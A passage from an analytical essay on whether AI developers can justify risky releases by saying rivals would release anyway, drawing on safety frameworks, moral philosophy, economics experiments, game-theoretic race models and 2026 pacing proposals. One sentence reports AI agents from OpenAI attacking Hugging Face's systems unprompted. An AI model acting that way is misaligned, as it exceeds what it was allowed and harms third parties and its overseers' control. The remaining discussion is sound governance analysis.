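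If Anthropic expects to have a highly capable model very soon, one of the two conditions for its commitment as a leader is already met. The other depends on how close its rivals are. Outsiders can't check much of the forecast, because Anthropic removed information that it thought could speed up other developers. That is a good reason, but such secrecy weakens the part of the Race to the Top in which public analysis of risk improves oversight.

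### What other developers allow themselves

Other leading companies also made allowances for what rivals might do in the frameworks they published in 2025. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that such a system had been released, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

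Google DeepMind argued more generally in its Frontier Safety Framework that some protections are worth much less to society unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Meta's danger thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, so a Meta model might not meet them if a rival had already released an equally capable one.

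OpenAI's clause described when the company could do less because of a rival's conduct, but required it to stay ahead of that rival on safety. Anthropic's appendix describes when the company must do more in response to its rivals, and sets no minimum if a rival is careless. A company bound by OpenAI's clause can always comply by being slightly safer than the worst developer. If several companies adopted the clause, each could point to another's lower standard, and standards could fall step by step without any company breaking its commitment.

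### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, staff and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

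The signatories include moral philosophers such as Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton, as well as accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Connor Leahy also signed, although he had defended EleutherAI's release of a language model in 2021.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center for AI Safety made three more specific charges against Anthropic: that it presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning about it, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

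Amodei's central claim is comparative, so these charges don't refute it even if they are all true. A company can be unsafe and still be safer than the one that would otherwise have its customers. But the charges do weaken the evidence for the claim. A company that drops commitments under competitive pressure may become more like its rivals over time. And if it lobbies against safety laws, it may lower the standards that every developer has to meet, which would count against whatever good its example does.

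Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, described the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Any developer could make this mistake. If each of five companies believes it is the most careful, at least four are wrong, yet all five have the same reason to build and to try to lead. A company's sincerity doesn't show that it is right, because it would feel just as sure if it were wrong. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more carefully.

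Holden Karnofsky, a funder of AI safety work who is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, wrote about this problem before these disputes. In his 2022 essay "Racing Through a Minefield", he wrote that careful developers had to move quickly enough to stay ahead of careless ones, but slowly enough not to cause a disaster themselves. A careful leader could then use its systems to protect others, for example by finding security flaws before attackers did. This gives a developer a reason to want a lead only if it will use that lead for protection and caution. Karnofsky had also warned in 2021 that people were likely to put too much weight on winning the competition and too little on caution.

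Anthropic's best reply to the charge of self-deception is to let other people check. Amodei has committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, and he reported in November that they had begun work. He also noted that a White House accord had since encouraged similar steps across the industry. He is less convincing when he defends the strategy itself. In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked why anyone should trust Anthropic after it had secretly circulated draft legislation to lawmakers. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) recounts that Amodei answered that the company's strategy had always been a race to the top. That strategy depends on Anthropic using its influence well, which is what such a critic doubts.

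### A safer product, displaced rivals and enough influence

The position holds only if the careful developer is safer than the companies that would otherwise serve its users. Anthropic's risk reports are useful evidence, but GovAI points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

To reduce harm, a careful developer must also draw enough of its users from worse products. Suppose Alder's model causes 2 serious incidents a year for every million users and Birch's causes 5. Alder attracts 100 million users, of whom 60 million would otherwise have used Birch's model and 40 million would have used none. Alder's users suffer 200 incidents a year. Without Alder, the 60 million would have suffered 300, so Alder prevents a net 100 incidents a year.

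In this example displacement is 60 percent, and Alder does some good as long as displacement exceeds 40 percent, which is Alder's incident rate divided by Birch's. If Alder were only a tenth safer than Birch, with 4.5 incidents per million users, more than 90 percent of its users would have to come from Birch for it to do any good. A slightly safer company that greatly enlarges the market therefore does harm, unless its influence on others makes up for it.

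Influence is harder to measure. Other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics*, a 2026 blog post, that shared pressure from regulators could also explain the similarity. The timing supports both explanations. OpenAI published its first framework three months after Anthropic's, before any law required one, but the British government had already asked leading companies to set out their safety policies.

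Finally, the gains must exceed the harm from accelerating competitors. Suppose Alder's example leads Birch to improve its safeguards, so that Birch's remaining 300 million users suffer 4.5 incidents per million each year instead of 5. That prevents another 150 incidents, bringing the total Alder has prevented to 250. But competition from Alder also makes Birch release its next model sooner, and that model causes 100 extra incidents a month. Alder has prevented a net 50 incidents if the model arrives two months sooner, but caused a net 50 if it arrives three months sooner.

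## The view that each agent answers for what it does

Bernard Williams thought an imaginary chemist should turn down a weapons job, even though a more zealous colleague would then get it. The example appears in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, in which Smart and Williams (1973) took opposite sides on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that leads to the most welfare overall.

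### George and the weapons laboratory

George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job, which supports the family, strains them all, especially the small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist answers that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the post will otherwise go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster. This is partly why the older chemist wants George to have it.

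If these predictions are right, a utilitarian has to tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would come more slowly. Williams objected that this reasoning makes George as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, a doctrine he called negative responsibility. The doctrine leaves out the idea that people have a special responsibility for their own acts that they don't have for other people's.

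Williams connected this idea with integrity, by which he meant that a person's actions come from his own convictions. George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments around which he has built his life. A utilitarian must count it as one satisfaction among many and give it up whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce a better outcome. The danger of the weapons becomes a reason for George to take the job because the other applicant is keener than he is, but it would be a reason to refuse if that applicant were lazier.

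A careful developer that reasons this way is in a similar position. The more reckless Birch is, the stronger Alder's reason to build, so the least scrupulous company in the industry has the most influence over what a careful one does.

We can't use integrity to decide which commitments deserve protection, since the keen applicant may be as devoted to weapons research as George is opposed to it. Integrity is also easier to attribute to people than to companies. An engineer deciding whether to join Alder is in much the same position as George, as was the physicist Joseph Rotblat when he had to decide whether to stay on the atomic bomb project. It is harder to say what a company loses when its board sets a commitment aside.

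Williams did not think people should always refuse. In his second example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to free the others if Jim shoots one villager himself. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. The villagers beg Jim to accept. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably, though not obviously, right that Jim should shoot, but that Jim couldn't settle the matter just by counting lives.

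Even so, if Jim refuses, he doesn't make Pedro shoot. Pedro has his own intentions, and Jim's refusal only gives him the opportunity. Williams remarked that if the captain had told Jim his refusal left no alternative, the captain "would have been lying, like most who use that phrase". A developer makes the same excuse when it says its competitors left it no choice.

### The charge of self-indulgence

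Williams expected critics to call refusal "self-indulgent squeamishness". They might say that Jim would be letting nineteen people die to spare himself a terrible memory. Williams admitted that the charge was powerful, but thought that critics who made it were assuming what they had to prove. If Jim's reluctance were only an unpleasant feeling, it would count for almost nothing against nineteen lives. But as Jim sees it, he is reluctant because killing the man would be wrong. Critics who call him squeamish are asking him to ignore that judgement without showing that it is mistaken.

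This answers the charge, but it doesn't show that Jim's judgement is correct. An engineer who turns down a job at Alder still has to explain what would be wrong with taking it, especially if her refusal will leave other people worse off. Accepting the job could also be self-indulgent. George would hate his work, but jobs at leading AI companies are well paid and often exciting, so people in AI are usually more tempted to accept than to refuse.

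Utilitarians sometimes defend refusal by pointing to its side effects, as Glover did. Williams doubted that these would support George's refusal, because George is too obscure to set a precedent and his own distress can't count for much if, by utilitarian standards, he has nothing to be distressed about.

### Responsible for what would have happened anyway

Williams's argument concerns what a person should do. Other philosophers have asked whether people are responsible for something that was bound to happen. In "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969), Harry Frankfurt imagined that a man called Black wants Jones to do something and has the power to make him do it. Black prefers to keep this hidden, so he will intervene only if Jones seems about to decide otherwise. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes.

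Jones could not have avoided doing it, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there. Frankfurt concluded that being unable to do otherwise excuses people only if it is the sole reason they acted as they did.

Alder's excuse is weaker than the one Jones could offer, because Birch can't force Alder to publish. At most, Birch can make sure that hospitals face the same attacks. Frankfurt's conclusion also suggests a test of Alder's sincerity. If Alder would have published its model for the revenue or prestige even without a rival, Birch played no part in the decision, just as Black played no part in Jones's. Plans to publish that Alder made before Birch had a model would be good evidence of this.

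In "Responsibility and Inevitability" (1991), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza extended the argument from acts to their results, arguing that people can be responsible for an outcome they could not have prevented. They considered how the outcome actually came about and ignored any backup that would have started only if the agent had acted differently. If the outcome would have depended on what the agent did without that backup, the agent can be responsible for it. Suppose Birch would publish its model only if Alder held back. If Alder releases its model, Birch never acts as the backup, and Alder can be responsible for the attacks its release made possible, although they were inevitable.

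Fischer and Ravizza thought that inevitability sometimes matters. In one of their examples, a missile is already flying towards Washington. Joan can divert it to a less crowded part of the city, but she can't stop it from hitting the city. If she diverts it, she is responsible for where it lands, but not for the fact that Washington is bombed. The missile, unlike an unused backup, is part of what actually happened.

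It therefore matters whether a rival's release is already under way or only waiting. If attackers have already downloaded Birch's weights, Alder is more like Joan. It answers for what its own model changes, such as which hospitals suffer, but not for hospitals being exposed. A rival that has set a release date falls between these cases, because its model isn't out yet but will come out whatever Alder does.

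They treated omissions differently from actions. In one example, John sees a child drowning and decides not to bother swimming out, unaware that sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. He is responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. By this reasoning, if a company never asked its rivals to hold back, and they would certainly have refused, it can be blamed for not asking but not for the failure to reach an agreement.

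An agent can be responsible for an act without having done wrong. Joan, for example, may deserve praise for diverting the missile. These arguments show that inevitability does not make Alder's release any less its own act, so Alder has to justify the release, but they don't settle whether Alder can.

### Joint harm and complicity

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes two assassins, each of whom would have killed the victim even if the other had not acted. They act wrongly because together they cause a death. His Harmless Torturers example, from the same book, works like Glover's hundred bandits. Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that very slightly increases the current on all of a thousand victims. The victims end the day in agony, although no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

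Parfit thought each torturer acted just as wrongly as if he had tortured one victim alone. On his view, an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if the agent knows it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The agents need not have planned these acts together, so the principle can apply to competitors.

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz based responsibility on what people intend. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference, and the city was already burning when many crews dropped their bombs. Kutz argued that each airman was nonetheless accountable for the destruction, because he had intentionally done his part in what the crews were doing together.

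This fits the staff of an AI company better than it fits competing companies. An Alder engineer who improves one component knows she is helping to produce the model, and she can't escape responsibility for the release by pointing out that a colleague could have done her share. Alder and Birch, however, have no joint project, and each would be glad if the other failed. To hold them jointly responsible, one needs a principle like Parfit's, which doesn't require a shared intention.

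In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. A person is complicit when they contribute to a wrong that someone else commits. To judge how much blame the contributor deserves, Lepora and Goodin multiply how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for contributing, and how much the contribution matters, then add something if the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. If Alder publishes its hospital model, the main wrongdoers are the attackers.

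| Factor | Alder publishes the weights | Alder offers hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong | Severe: attacks can interrupt patients' treatment | The same for each attack |
| Voluntariness | High: competition is pressure, not force | High |
| Knowledge | Alder knows that attackers want such a tool | It may also learn of particular attacks by monitoring use |
| Centrality | Low if Birch's equivalent is already out, higher the longer Birch would take | Lower if monitoring stops most attackers |
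| Reversibility | None once people have copies | Alder can bar an attacker or withdraw the model |
| Shared purpose | None | None |

"Someone else would have done it" bears mainly on centrality, which is how essential the contribution was. Lepora and Goodin require only that a contribution be potentially essential, so an available replacement usually reduces complicity without removing it. Suppose the centrality of Alder's contribution is 0.5 if Birch is several months behind and 0.1 if Birch is a day behind. All else equal, Alder's blame is four-fifths lower in the second case, but Alder still has to explain why it chose an irreversible form of release.

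Complicity can be justified. Lepora and Goodin discuss aid workers in camps for Rwandan refugees, where the organisers of the 1994 genocide controlled much of the aid. Feeding the refugees also strengthened the killers. An aid worker could reasonably decide to stay, but she would still be contributing to something terrible and would have reason to limit that contribution. The same applies to a developer that decides to release an AI system because its rivals would release one anyway.

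### Experiments on the excuse

Economists have tested how people behave when they can use this excuse. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people, mostly students, a choice between receiving €10 and saving laboratory mice. Participants first watched a video of mice being gassed. Of these, 124 each decided the fate of one mouse. The other 128 were in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Group members chose at the same time, and if even one took the money, all eight mice died. Everyone who took the money received the full €10.

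Of the participants who decided alone, 46.0 percent chose to kill a mouse. In the groups, 58.6 percent chose to kill, although a decisive choice there would kill eight mice instead of one. The laboratory would have gassed all these mice anyway because it had no use for them, but participants learned this only afterwards.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with another 481 people, who could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In the groups, the charity received €120 only if all eight members gave up their money. Some groups decided one member at a time, and each person knew what the earlier ones had chosen.

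| Choice | Deciding alone | In groups, all at once | In groups, one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took €10 and let mice die | 46.0% | 58.6% | Not tested |
| Kept €10 instead of donating | 39.7% | 58.3% | 72.1% |

People who took the money in groups were usually right that their choice made no difference. Every group of eight lost its mice. At the rates observed, the chance that a participant's seven partners had all refused the money was about 0.2 percent, yet roughly half the participants put it above 10 percent. With more accurate beliefs, even more would probably have taken the money. When the researchers repeated the charity experiment with the same groups deciding at once, the share keeping the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points, but it barely changed among people who decided alone.

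But the excuse was true partly because so many people used it. Falk and colleagues estimated from the participants' choices and beliefs that only 8.9 percent would have taken €10 if they alone had decided the fate of eight mice. If everyone in the groups had acted that way, about 47 percent of the groups would have saved their mice, but none did.

When members chose one by one, about 95 percent of those who knew an earlier member had already lost the donation took the money. Only 43.3 percent of the people who went first took it, close to the figure for people deciding alone. Participants seem to have treated harm already done very differently from harm that others might do later, much as Fischer and Ravizza do.

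In the mouse experiment, 17.9 percent of the people who were certain that their choice would make no difference still refused the money, as Williams might have wished. The researchers estimated that 13.6 percent of participants would refuse whatever they believed about the others, though some of these may have misunderstood the rules.

Social norms may make the excuse less tempting. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested in experiments whether people are more willing to take a selfish option when someone else could take it instead. Their 2017 working paper of the same title reported that people were more willing to do so when no social norm existed, but did not use the excuse when a norm classed the selfish act as immoral. The published version concluded only that the data were consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

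If the pattern holds for AI companies, the excuse should be most tempting for a new kind of release, before people agree on what is acceptable. Companies would also have an interest in keeping the norms vague. Still, the experiments involved small sums and mostly strangers. Abellan also points out in *If I don't buy it, someone else will* that researchers have mainly studied this reasoning outside markets.

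The excuse may also affect whether people want rules for everyone. In experiments by Holzmann (2026), some participants learned that if they refrained from buying something polluting, another consumer could buy it instead. Their support for a carbon price fell by five percentage points, but only when the revenue would go to the general state budget. This is awkward for developers who say they can't hold back alone but would welcome regulation, because a carbon price applies to everyone, and the thought that someone else would pollute anyway should have made it more attractive.

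Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, found that people hold someone more responsible for an outcome when that person would have been harder to replace. Everyday moral judgement therefore lies between Williams's emphasis on whose act it was and the view that only the difference the act made matters. This doesn't prove either view right, since most people could be mistaken.

### When refusal makes catastrophe likelier

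The view is hardest to defend when refusing would make a disaster more likely. Suppose Alder's withdrawal from AI development would raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected 80 million deaths. A rule that forbade Alder to take part whatever the consequences would give Alder's clean record more weight than those lives. Many philosophers who think some acts are wrong in themselves accept that prohibitions on such acts can be overridden when enough is at stake, and Williams's verdict on Jim suggests that he would have agreed.

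The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced this problem when he decided to join Anthropic after about seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, where he mostly worked on risks from AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10 percent or more. He thought that Anthropic itself might cause the disaster, that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser world would not yet allow any company to build superintelligence. He also thought that the medical and economic benefits could not justify the risk at present, and that every viable justification appealed to the possibility that someone else would build superintelligence instead.

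He took the job anyway, to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm and that the world would look worse to him without it, though he noted that the comparison must also account for what its staff would otherwise be doing. His decision did not rest entirely on this judgment, since he argued that a particular person's work can be good even at a company that does harm overall.

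Carlsmith recognised that someone who joins a harmful institution should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it does, and that joining may be wrong even if her own work does more good than harm. He did not try to settle in general whether it is wrong, but he had a fairly strong intuition that some safety researchers he knew were right to work at AI companies. That is honest, but it leaves the central moral premise resting on an intuition about friends and colleagues, and George had the opposite intuition.

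One reader replied that the essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith had overlooked the option of campaigning for an international treaty to restrain all the developers. Another answered that Carlsmith simply weighed the objections differently. The first reader had a point about the alternatives. Williams himself warned that examples like George's arbitrarily limit the choices. Carlsmith could have done many other things, whereas George has poor health, a struggling family and only one job offer. Carlsmith said that most of his doubts about the move concerned whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere.

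A reader of the LessWrong copy of the essay asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable accepting shares in the company. The reader argued that someone who helps decide how a model should behave ought not to stand to lose a lot of money by concluding that further training or deployment is unsafe. Carlsmith had promised to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the shares lose their value, but he accepted that some risk of bias remained. Jim's case raises no such suspicion of bias, because he had nothing to gain from shooting anyone.

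Jim's case differs from an AI company's in other ways that matter more. Jim knows almost exactly what will happen if he refuses, while Alder can only guess at what its withdrawal would do. The man Jim shoots would have died anyway, and the villagers are begging him to accept. Similarly, a surgeon may normally attempt an operation that could kill a dying patient only if the patient agrees. The public has never agreed to let Alder run a risk of extinction on its behalf.

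That guess can easily be wrong even about whether taking part helps. Suppose Alder believes that taking part lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 9. If there is an even chance that taking part instead raises it to 12 percent, taking part adds half a percentage point to the risk on average. High stakes strengthen the case for taking part only to the extent that Alder can trust its estimate, and a mistake does more harm when the stakes are higher.

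Carlsmith considered the objection that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by competing but all would do better if they held back together. If developers reason alike, each might do best to choose the policy it wants them all to follow. He replied that some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic can't expect them to hold back if it does. That is a fair answer about those competitors, but if only one company would continue regardless and it is two years behind, the others could still hold back together for most of that time. To use Carlsmith's reply, Alder would need to know how far behind that company is and whether Alder's own releases are helping it catch up.

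## The view that developers create the race they cite

Alder says it has to release its model because Birch is about to release one. Birch says the same about Alder. Both predictions may come true only because both companies act on them. If so, a developer that tells the public "they will do it anyway" is helping to sustain the situation it describes.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing to superintelligence, Anthropic leads others to race too. He thinks its good example on safety does little to make up for this, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues more broadly that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable," because regulation shapes what the market rewards, and the present race for customers and investors results partly from how little regulation there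 is.

Neither argument shows that Birch would slow down if Alder did. That depends on what each company most wants.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, can each hold back a dangerous model or race to release it. In the tables below, 4 is a company's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and Alder's score comes first in each cell. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company's best outcome is to race while the other holds back.

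| Prisoner's dilemma | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Alder races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Birch does, Alder scores one point more by racing. The same is true for Birch, so both race and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. For Alder, "they will anyway" is then a fixed fact, because no promise or example from Alder changes what is best for Birch.

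In an assurance game, each company would most like both to hold back.

| Assurance game | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Alder races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here Alder does best by doing whatever Birch does. With these scores, it should hold back if it thinks Birch is more than 50 percent likely to hold back too. Whether "they will anyway" is true depends on what the companies believe, because both will release if both believe it and both will hold back if neither does.

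In an assurance game, a forecast can come true because someone made it. Suppose Birch thinks Alder is 60 percent likely to hold back and plans to hold back too. Alder's chief executive then tells a Senate committee that nobody can stop this technology. Birch lowers its estimate to 45 percent and races, so the executive's forecast appears correct.

Trust is harder to maintain among many developers. Suppose Alder has four rivals, any one of which could spoil the benefits of restraint. If they decide independently, Alder must think each is about 84 percent likely to hold back to be 50 percent sure that all four will. A single rival that would race whatever the others did can be enough to make everyone race.

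Both games can produce the same race, so racing alone doesn't show which game companies are in. Americans debating the hydrogen bomb in 1949 faced the same uncertainty. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes their definition, in which each agent "believes it is in their interest to defect rather than cooperate". In an assurance game, that belief would be mistaken if the others were ready to hold back.

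Askell and her co-authors listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the scores in the tables: developers gain a lot if all cooperate, lose a lot if none do, lose little by cooperating alone, and gain little by exploiting the others. Companies and governments can change all five.

### How rivalry lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI affects safety. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

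A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the team's "enmity", which is 0 if it doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level in equilibrium is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose Alder leads Birch by 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. Alder chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If Alder chose 0.6, Birch could overtake it with a safety level just below 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to Birch, while losing to Alder would be worth only 0.3 (0.6 times 0.5). The chance of disaster would be 80 percent with an enmity of 1 and zero with an enmity of 0.2 or less.

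Birch's safety level in the first case is 0.2. If Alder became any more careful, Birch would win and the chance of disaster would rise from 60 to 80 percent. Alder could truthfully say that if it had been more careful, someone else would have built the AI less safely. But Birch is so careless only because it is trying to beat Alder. If neither company minded losing, both could be completely safe.

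In the model, adding more teams can also make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, giving the teams more information about capabilities can have the same effect, because a team that knows its rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut safety, while one that doesn't know may leave itself some margin.

The model covers a single race with a single winner. Real developers release new AI systems every few months and can respond to what the others did last time, so they have more chances to build or lose trust than the model allows.

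### The most optimistic developer decides

A harmful release can also happen without any rivalry. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg considered a group of well-meaning people, each of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If they judge the step independently, the person who most overestimates its value is the most likely to take it. The group therefore acts too often, even if its members' judgements are right on average.

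Suppose that publishing a model would do more harm than good, and that five developers could each publish it. Each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do more good than harm. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent, so there is a 41 percent chance that someone publishes. With 20 developers, that chance is 88 percent. If the five agreed to publish only when a majority was in favour, the chance of publication would be under 1 percent.

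The more developers there are, the likelier it is that one of them will publish, which seems to support the excuse. But if Alder has correctly judged the model harmful, the chance that at least one of the other four will publish is only 34 percent. If Alder and every other developer that sees the danger treat that chance as a reason to publish, the model is certain to come out.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position give some weight to what the rest of the group thinks. Group members can share their evidence before acting, or defer to a vote or a legitimate institution. A developer that is the only one in favour of a release should suspect that it is mistaken.

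The calculation assumes that developers make independent mistakes. If all five rely on the same flawed safety test, they will tend to be wrong together. The chance that someone publishes then falls towards 10 percent, but a vote no longer helps much. A group can be too cautious if any member has a veto, since the most pessimistic member then decides.

### Developers who reason alike

Carlsmith considered the argument that developers who reason alike should each choose the policy they want all of them to follow. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defended the same reasoning for the prisoner's dilemma in *Scientific American* in 1983 and called it superrationality.

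The idea doesn't require the players to be identical. Let *r* be the probability that Birch makes the same choice as Alder. With the scores in the first table, Alder's expected score is 3*r* + (1 − *r*) if it holds back and 2*r* + 4(1 − *r*) if it races. Holding back gives the higher expected score if *r* is more than 0.75.

Causal decision theorists reject this calculation because they think Alder should consider only what its choice would cause, and its choice doesn't affect what Birch does. Whatever Birch has decided, Alder scores one more point by racing. Evidential decision theorists reply that Alder should choose the act that would give it the best evidence of a good outcome. Philosophers have argued about this for decades.

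How much we can infer about one AI company from another's choice depends on why their choices match. If Alder and Birch employ similar people who read the same arguments, Alder's decision to hold back may be good evidence that Birch will too. If both race because their investors insist, the same decision would mostly show that Alder's investors are unusual.

The similarity also weakens the excuse in a way that doesn't depend on either decision theory. If Birch plans to release because its staff expected Alder to release, then Alder is partly citing its own behaviour when it cites Birch's plan as evidence that the release is inevitable.

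Alder doesn't need Hofstadter's argument if Birch can see what Alder does before making its own decision. In an assurance game, a developer that can see a rival holding back has an ordinary reason to hold back too.

### Talk of an unstoppable race

If forecasts influence what rivals do, it matters who makes them and who hears them. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach examines six Senate hearings, about 15 hours of testimony, and identifies inevitability as one of three ideas that industry representatives often voiced and senators took up. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia testified that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Dally was right about algorithms that anyone could already look up, but the metaphor doesn't fit a model that its developer has not yet trained or released.

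Leach points out that industry witnesses contradicted themselves by describing AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that anything beyond light regulation would stall it. They could reconcile these claims by saying that regulation would stall AI only in the United States while other countries carried on. The argument then depends on what those countries would do, and Leach found that witnesses and senators often treated hostile competition with China as a given. She chose representative examples rather than counting statements, so her study can't show how common such talk was or whether it changed any senator's vote.

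In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Stephen Cave warned that merely talking about a race could be dangerous, because it makes countries feel less secure and leaves less room for discussing how to develop AI well. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence in the way many Americans claimed. He thought the claim could become true if the United States acted on it.

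A government can change its aims or conceal them, so evidence of this kind soon becomes dated. Companies may also race without their government's direction, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has openly said it aims to build AI with general human abilities. But his argument still puts the burden of proof on people who justify a release by what China will do.

### What developers offered in 2026

In 2026 several developers, starting with Anthropic in June, said publicly what they would do if their rivals held back. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, but added that this was "not inevitable". According to Felstead, the company wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". It thought a credible pause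 would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreement on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would judge.

In July, staff at AI laboratories issued a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei took up the phrase for his essay in September. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that developers in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement.

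Parekh (2026) reported in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the heads of three rivals, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had dissented two days earlier. Neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea.

In November Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's example of a milestone, a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities"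 at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's figure had been about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures "in kind", but argued that loss alone was a poor basis for a limit.

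| Author | What the author undertook to do or did | What remained conditional or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Stated that it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did | The whole pause |
| Laboratory staff, July | Supported pacing in public | Any action by their employers |
| Amodei, September | Committed Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators | Limits on the speed of progress |
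| Pachocki, November | Published OpenAI's loss figures | The common limits, including where to set them |
| Amodei, November | Adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve later ones | Longer waits and pacing for the whole industry, set by law |
| Kaplan, December | Published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures | Any limit |

These offers show that leading developers would rather slow down together than race, or at least want people to think so. But they don't show that the developers are in an assurance game, because a promise to pause if everyone else verifiably pauses also makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma prefer joint restraint to a race, since it gives each of them a payoff of 3 instead of 2. They would sign an agreement that bound everyone, but each would break it if it could.

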